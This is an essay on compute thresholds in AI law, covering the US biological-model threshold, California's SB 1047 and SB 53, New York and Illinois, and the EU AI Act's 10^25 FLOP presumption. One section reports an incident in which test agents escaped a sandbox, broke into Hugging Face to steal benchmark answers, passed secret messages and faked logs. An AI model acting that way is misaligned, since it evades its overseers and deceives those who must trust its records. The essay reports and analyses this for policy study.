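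*Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes rapid growth in the training compute of biological models from 2017 to 2021, followed by a notable slowdown. Epoch AI had found that this compute grew eight- to tenfold a year over about six years. Three more years at that rate would have taken the largest model from 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023 to between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26, as much as the biggest language models. The known figures in Epoch AI's newer collection of 1,196 models instead range from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP, though most of the models have no compute estimate.

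### Arguments over separate thresholds

The case for a separate threshold is that the same amount of compute produces different abilities in different fields. xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, was among the most advanced protein models in the world but was only about the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A separate threshold could let the government examine a handful of biological models without also examining ordinary chatbots.

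Outside scrutiny also has a practical use, because few developers appear to check their own models for risk. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of other biological models, and documented risk assessments for only 2.5 per cent of all the models in its collection. Most of these models may well be harmless. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites Evo 2 as an example of how quickly the tools are improving.

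The main objection is that compute poorly predicts what a biological model can do. Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data limit the field more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. If so, a threshold would tend to pick out the wrong models, covering a large model trained on plant and yeast proteins but missing a small one trained on more sensitive data. An alternative is to restrict access to the most sensitive data, but this would hinder legitimate research and couldn't withdraw data that are already public.

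Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. About one in five models in the newer collection started from an existing model, most often a version of ESM-2. A regulator that counted only the new computation would miss most of these projects.

The lower threshold also left a gap because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included protein and genetic databases. Epoch AI thinks it probably fell outside the lower threshold because most of its data was text. Epoch AI also considered a hypothetical general model trained with 10^25 operations on about 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, and biological data would still be a minority of the total. Such a model might match a specialised one that had to be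 reported, while staying well below the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers could also have avoided the lower threshold deliberately by adding more text.

About 100 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could reach the threshold of 10^23 operations in a month. A university can rent that many, and satellite images wouldn't reveal them, so the physical features that make frontier training easy to monitor are mostly absent. Officials would have had to rely on developers to report honestly, perhaps checking their reports against cloud companies' records.

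The lower threshold for biological models seems defensible as an easy way to find a few models worth asking about, as long as nobody assumes that models below it are safe. It would have been a bad basis for a licence or a ban. The objections to it are considerably stronger than those to the general threshold, where compute is at least a rough guide to ability.

### After the revocation

Because Congress had never passed the rules, a new president could revoke them alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy since then, from making AI systems safe to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials are to select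 the models by testing their hacking abilities on a classified benchmark. The threshold is based on capability and concerns misuse, and participation is voluntary.

The US still had no broad federal law on AI in biology in November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The White House had issued two narrower policies that year. In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set limits on dangerous laboratory work, including work based on a computer-generated design. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as building a model, unless the research involves an entity of concern, for example a particular foreign country. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy also creates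 an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

The other policy, from November, requires laboratories with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that this makes suppliers and their customers responsible, and not necessarily the people who build the models. The policy is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against misuse, because a design on a computer does no harm until somebody makes it. Screening works equally well whether the model that produced the design was trained with 10^21 operations or 10^24. But it relies on suppliers recognising dangerous sequences, and the government's standards institute has warned that current screening tools might not detect some AI-designed ones.

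The European Union's rules are unlikely to fill the gap. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the duty to assess biological risks applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that a model handling only DNA or proteins may not count as general-purpose.

The US federal government therefore no longer uses either of the order's model thresholds to require reports. State laws, beginning with California's, still use the 10^26 figure, but California's legislators didn't adopt the lower threshold for biological models.

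## California's frontier AI bills and what crossing the threshold requires

The California legislature has passed two frontier AI bills, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener and both with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't cause a catastrophe. SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires the largest developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them. Comparing the two is a good way to find out whether people who agree on a threshold still agree on it when the duty attached to it changes.

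### The duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

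Over time, the cost test would probably have mattered more than the compute test. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at a cloud price of $1.44 each. At $1 an hour, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The effective compute threshold would have kept rising as computing got cheaper, whereas someone worried about misuse would want it to fall.

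The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This comparison seems designed to spare courts from deciding whether a model can intend anything.

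Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, have a way to shut everything down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests and described when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and complying with the law. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

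Alice, who fears misuse, and Bea, who fears misalignment, would both have liked much of this. Alice's first demands included protection against theft, and Bea's included limits on internal use. The shutdown requirement, widely known as a "kill switch", would have helped Bea more in practice, because developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled, and an attacker who had stolen or downloaded the parameters would have had a separate copy. Michigan Public (2024) nevertheless described the requirement as a response both to systems that people misused and to systems that went rogue.

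In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, stressed that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and doesn't require anyone to prevent every harm. Sunstein noticed that lawmakers use this kind of wording when they can't agree on anything more specific. SB 1047 would have left courts to decide how much care is reasonable, which depends on what might go wrong. Jurors who shared Alice's view would ask whether the company had guarded the parameters and tested its safeguards against determined users. Jurors who shared Bea's would also ask whether it had tested the model for deception before deploying it.

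### Newsom's objection about small models

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

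The objection about small models is fair, as the biological models covered by the 2023 executive order show. It supports adding a second test for specialised models, as that order did, but gives little reason to leave the largest models unregulated. Like the case for the order's biological threshold, the objection is mainly about misuse.

The complaint about settings assumes that the danger depends on where people use a model. That assumption is sensible for software that screens job applicants, but it works less well for a model that could help design a weapon in any setting or cause damage while its developer is still testing it. Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that nobody could enforce limits on use against users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

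Another reply, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, came a month after the veto. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive. Without a threshold, every start-up would have to test every new model, and only the biggest companies could afford to comply. Training compute is closely tied to cost, so a compute threshold puts the burden on companies that can pay. Regulators could instead use the number of users or the harm a model has done, but they would know these only after release. The article accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and, like Heim and Koessler, would base any restrictions on test results.

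Exempting small developers is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are bad for innovation, but it doesn't show that small models are safe, and the law will miss any dangerous models those developers build. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

### Who took which side on SB 1047

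The bill's supporters included people known for worrying about each kind of risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist, has warned for years about engineered pandemics. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, the advocacy group Encode, and Economic Security California. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also wrote to the governor to support it.

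Few opponents argued that the bill addressed one kind of catastrophe at the expense of the other. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The computer scientist Andrew Ng preferred narrower measures against present harms, such as a ban on deepfake pornography. OpenAI also opposed the bill. Many critics warned that it would burden start-ups and developers who publish their models' parameters.

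The debate over SB 1047 is some evidence that the case for compute controls doesn't depend on AI having goals. People who feared misuse and people who feared misalignment both supported the bill, even though it imposed a demanding duty. The main disagreement was over whether either kind of catastrophe was likely enough to justify the burden. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it.

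### SB 53 and the duty to publish

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law and calls it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists three things the model might be doing: giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who wants to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human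 oversight. The legislature's findings also mention "malicious uses and malfunctions".

Both California bills define AI as a system that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", whereas the executive order's definition referred to "human-defined objectives". A court could apply California's wording to a system with an aim that nobody gave it, without deciding whether today's models have such aims.

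SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and other material changes, so fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold. Any developer with a model above it must publish a short report with each new model, on topics such as its intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

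Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to the results, protect their models' parameters and manage the risks of using models internally. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of internal use. Only these larger companies can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

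| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Financial test | Training compute costs more than $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties |
| Before training | Shutdown ability, security and a safety protocol | No separate duty |
| Internal use | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state |
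| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes a report |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |

Companies can decide almost everything that goes in the framework. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. This makes it easy for Alice and Bea to support the same text. A company can write mostly about weapons and hackers if it shares Alice's views, or mostly about deception and control if it shares Bea's. Neither woman can use the law to make a company that disagrees with her take her concern seriously, although every framework has to include something about models that circumvent oversight.

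The revenue test suits Alice better than Bea. A company with little revenue probably has few customers, so fewer people might misuse its model. But a well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model far above 10^26 operations and run it on its own servers, and its revenue would be a poor guide to the danger. The test will also matter more as more models exceed the compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

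SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of employees who qualify. An engineer in another role who noticed a model tampering with its logs might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

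### Whether the weaker duty won the support

Newsom's signing of SB 53 is the best evidence that the duty mattered. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same compute threshold and no special rule for small models. His experts may have persuaded him that the threshold was reasonable. It seems at least as likely that the threshold bothered him less once crossing it no longer exposed a company to a ban on releasing its model.

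Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that lobbying had weakened SB 53, which gave the technology industry some of what it wanted. The industry group TechNet still wanted amendments when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed the bill, though the committee noted that some groups might not have caught up with the latest changes. OpenAI also opposed the bill. The weaker duty won over the governor, but some of the companies that had fought SB 1047 still objected.

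Encode sponsored both versions of the bill, and a floor analysis by the California Legislature lists the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the other sponsors of SB 53. These groups accepted a weaker bill because the alternative was probably another veto, not because they had concluded that publication was sufficient.

### New York, Illinois and the arrival of audits

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores, and Illinois's SB 315 copy the Californian model and take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), New York and Illinois also require large developers to register in some form and help pay for the state's oversight.

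Illinois went further by requiring audits. Starting in 2028, every developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor once a year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor will check compliance with the law, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit, the Illinois Senate Democrats said when the governor signed the bill. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

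Under SB 53, by contrast, officials have few ways to learn whether a company follows its own framework. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor can look at internal records that reporters, whistleblowers and the attorney general would not normally see. Alice benefits because the auditor will check the company's security, and Bea benefits because the auditor will check how the company handles unreleased models.

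The audit has limits for both of them. A company that promises little can pass easily, because the law doesn't say how much risk is too much. Timing is also a problem for Bea. The hypothetical training run described earlier took 87 days, so a company could train and deploy a model between audits.

SB 315 also complicates the idea that weaker duties win more support. It requires more than SB 53, yet it passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to the website anintent, which cites NBC News. Particle News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while trade groups worried about liability and the effects on open-source work. The companies may have wanted a common standard across the states, or found that audits of their own promises would be only a small burden. SB 1047 would have forbidden using or releasing a model if the risk was too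 high, and none of the three enacted laws includes such a rule. That rule, rather than the number of obligations, seems to have been the most contentious part of the bill.

### The first year of SB 53

An incident in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known cyberattack that AI systems carried out on their own before their public release. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

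At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He meant the law's definition of a critical safety incident, not the compute threshold. As Arnold and Llerena explain, three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and even a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The fourth kind occurs when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

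This definition brings back the disagreement over whether AI has goals, which the compute threshold avoids. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to define if it depends on what an AI agent intends. Someone who doubts that AI has goals might say that the agents simply used every available means to finish their task. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The research nonprofit METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages, and Mission Local reports that they also faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes deception easier to argue, but the state would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had risen, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

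They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose safety and security failures. Alice and Bea could both apply that rule to the Hugging Face attack and get the same answer.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the failure of important controls, neither of which depends on deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. The bill's ban on risky internal use had an exception for reasonable evaluation, which might have applied here. SB 1047's clearest advantage is that an auditor would already have been checking OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI seems to have concluded that SB 53 was too weak,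 and in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in other ways. In February it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). In September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both accusations rely on OpenAI's own promises because SB 53 itself contains few standards.

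Outsiders can't easily tell how well the rest of the law is working. Developers file incident reports and summaries of internal risks through a confidential system, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the public has no right to see them. The first anonymised summary of incidents is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

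In November 2026, after serving OpenAI with a subpoena, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

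His lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and argue that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court accepts this argument, it can hold OpenAI responsible without deciding whether the agents had goals or how much compute their training took.

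## The European Union's 10^25 threshold and how a fixed number ages

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, and imposes more duties on companies whose models cross it. They must test their models for dangers and reduce the ones they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that don't, or order their models off the market. Alice, who fears misuse, and Bea, who fears misalignment, both have reason to welcome these rules. But European negotiators settled on the number in December 2023, and the same amount of compute now produces a much more capable model. To correct for this, one of them might well want to raise the threshold and the other to lower it.

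### A presumption that the provider can contest

The Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, must prepare some documents for nearly all these models, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video.

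The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", and the formal test is a model's capabilities, not its training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

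According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The second part matters most, because a provider can learn this well before it reaches the threshold. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 FLOP on about day 18 of 67, but Meta must have known roughly how many chips and tokens it would use long before then. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that notice can fall due before training is complete. Erben and colleagues would start the two-week period when a developer commits resources to pre-training. Bea therefore gets an early warning from the EU that she doesn't get from California.

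When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists criteria including the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and the European Commission also lists test results, user numbers and access to tools. This power could reach a small model that turned out to be very good at hacking, though perhaps not a protein model.

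According to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the compute to be counted includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and stays under the threshold. If a model with 400 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, generating that text took another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to notify.

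Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

### Four risks under one trigger

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, gives providers in the upper tier four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

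The article doesn't specify which risks. One of the recitals mentions both intentional misuse and problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, so the legislators had both groups' fears in mind. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a document from July 2025 that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing is the easiest way to show that they comply with Article 55. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

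- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

A sceptic about AI goals could accept the definition of loss of control, because it is about what humans can do. But the Code also names misalignment, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking as possible causes, and it calls for companies to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. This comes much closer to assuming that AI might have goals than anything in the American laws. It appears in the instructions for testing rather than in the compute threshold, which is consistent with the argument so far.

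A signatory of the European Code has to cover both Alice's and Bea's concerns properly, which a company writing its own framework under California's SB 53 does not. The signatory must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and keep developing, selling or using the model only while the risk stays within that limit. It should run lighter tests at set points along the way, which it may define by training compute. This is close to Bea's request for tests during the run, though the company does the testing and sets its own limit.

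The European Commission reports on its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused, but it still has the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it fulfils them.

The EU is therefore the best example so far of people with different fears accepting a substantial duty. The same 10^25 threshold requires a company to do real work on both kinds of risk.

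### How many models exceed the threshold

In 2023, only four models exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 165 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. The figure of 165 is the median forecast.

They didn't simply extend a curve of past counts. They forecast how much compute the industry will have and worked out how many models of each size it could pay for:

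1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers spend 40 per cent of it on training models that they release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. The rest goes on inference, experiments and other uses.
3. Most of the training compute goes to the biggest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of it, and Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues.
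4. The largest single run takes somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's training compute.
5. A computer then draws models at random until the compute in each size class runs out, and repeats the exercise 1,000 times with different assumptions.

Much of the uncertainty comes from step 4. If one run uses half the year's compute, at most one other developer can match it, but if it uses 5 per cent, there is enough compute for 20 runs of that size.

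| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Released that year, within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside the predicted range. I would not put much weight on that, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023 and the ranges were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the real number was 54. The result for the end of 2024 is somewhat more encouraging. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run by hand.

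By April 2025 Epoch AI's count of models above the threshold had reached 30, with six of them released in the previous two months. At that rate of three a month, there would be about 90 by the end of 2026, which is above the median forecast but well inside the range. Fewer would fall under the Act, since some models are never sold in Europe and the Act may not cover image and video generators. On the other hand, the database leaves out models that nobody considers notable.

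The growth is a problem for the Act's own logic because a model can now qualify as a systemic risk while being nowhere near the most advanced. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic-risk models as the most advanced "at that point in time" and says that a handful of companies develop them. The largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used five times the threshold, and Grok 4's used about fifty times.

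Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best when they pick out the top 10 to 20 models. A threshold that moved with the largest run would do roughly that, as the last column of the table shows. But companies would find it harder to plan around, because a rival's training run could change their own legal position. Kumar and Manning suggest reducing this problem by fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period.

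### What 10^25 operations can buy

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called existing thresholds shortsighted and expected them to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, soon outperformed.

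"Smaller" here refers to parameters, which exaggerates the contrast. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters but trained on some 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The newer model had about a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large change for less than a year.

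Hooker would still use compute, but would combine it with other measures of risk and adjust thresholds as new models are released. Erben and colleagues, who include one of the leading advocates of compute governance, recommend something fairly similar for the EU. Critics and supporters of compute thresholds disagree more about whether a crude filter is worth having than about how crude it is.

#### Better algorithms

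*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given prediction error fell across language models from 2012 to 2023. It halved about every eight months, which makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year, though the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Prediction error is only a proxy for what legislators care about, such as whether a model can give useful help with a weapon. The compute needed for that might fall faster or slower.

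DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a hard mathematics competition, and anyone could download it. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training added to this, but the total was probably less than half the European threshold. A model that competed with the best in the world would therefore have stayed in the lower tier unless the Commission designated it.

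#### More compute at the moment of use

A model can also become more capable after training ends. OpenAI's o1 works through a problem at length before it answers, and it does better with more compute for that work. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, the model solved 74 per cent of the problems in that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination with one attempt at each. When OpenAI let it make 1,000 attempts at each problem and used another program to choose among them, the figure rose to 93 per cent with no change in the model's parameters or training compute.

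This weakens the training threshold but not the broader case for governing compute, because somebody still has to supply the chips. It also helps some people more than others, since a criminal with a downloaded model and a few rented chips can gain a little extra ability, while a frontier company can devote an entire data centre to one problem. That should worry Bea in particular, because the company might use that capacity for research into the next model, where no customer would see it.

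#### Copying from a larger model

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a bigger one. DeepSeek generated about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1, and used them to fine-tune existing models from Alibaba and Meta. In DeepSeek's own tests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 73 per cent of the same mathematics problems. The same starting model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

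If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the European threshold. The recital on synthetic data would add the compute used to generate the examples, which is also small. It wouldn't add the compute used to train R1 itself, though davidad's rule about a model's ancestry would.

Erben and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, and they cite reasoning at inference time and synthetic data as causes. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion a month after R1 appeared. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. That seems right to me for comparing models trained in the same year with similar methods, but it does little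 to justify keeping any number fixed for five years.

### A falling threshold and a rising one

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect lets more people afford to train a model of a given ability, and the performance effect lets everyone, including the companies already ahead, train a better model on the same budget. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and spread to everybody else later.

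Suppose that a model needs 10^25 FLOP today to give a novice real help with a pathogen, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After four years they are 3^4 = 81 times as efficient, and the same ability needs only

10^25 ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

With Ho and colleagues' slowest halving time, 14 months, it would need about 9 × 10^23, and with their fastest, 5 months, about 1.3 × 10^22.

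Alice's threshold has to fall by two thirds each year to keep covering this ability. Bea's threshold can rise with the frontier, about fivefold a year, if she mainly worries about systems more capable than any researchers have studied.

| Years from now | Threshold for a fixed ability | Threshold that follows the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
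| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^27 |

They both start at 10^25, and after four years their numbers differ by a factor of about 50,000, even though their views haven't changed. They agreed at first only because 10^25 happened to suit both of them in the year they were asked.

Bea should be a little more careful than the table suggests, because better algorithms affect her too. If it takes a year to learn whether a model is safe, the most capable models she has experience with are last year's. A developer can now match them with a third of the compute, so her threshold should be a third of last year's largest run, or one fifteenth of this year's. It still rises fivefold a year, and it isn't far from Kumar and Manning's line at a tenth of the largest run.

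After four years, Alice's threshold would be nearly as low as the US order's threshold for biological models, and the training runs above it would be just as hard to find. It would also nearly match the figure that the Commission's guidelines use to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so almost every model under the Act would be in the upper tier and need the testing required there.

Pilz, Heim and Brown don't think governments can rely on containing an ability permanently. They want the leading developers to look for dangerous abilities and tell governments what they find, so that everyone else has some time to prepare before the abilities spread. Narayanan and Kapoor would approve of the preparation, though not of every part of the proposal. On this view, Alice also needs the frontier threshold as an early warning, but she can't use a training threshold to keep an old ability out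 of people's hands.

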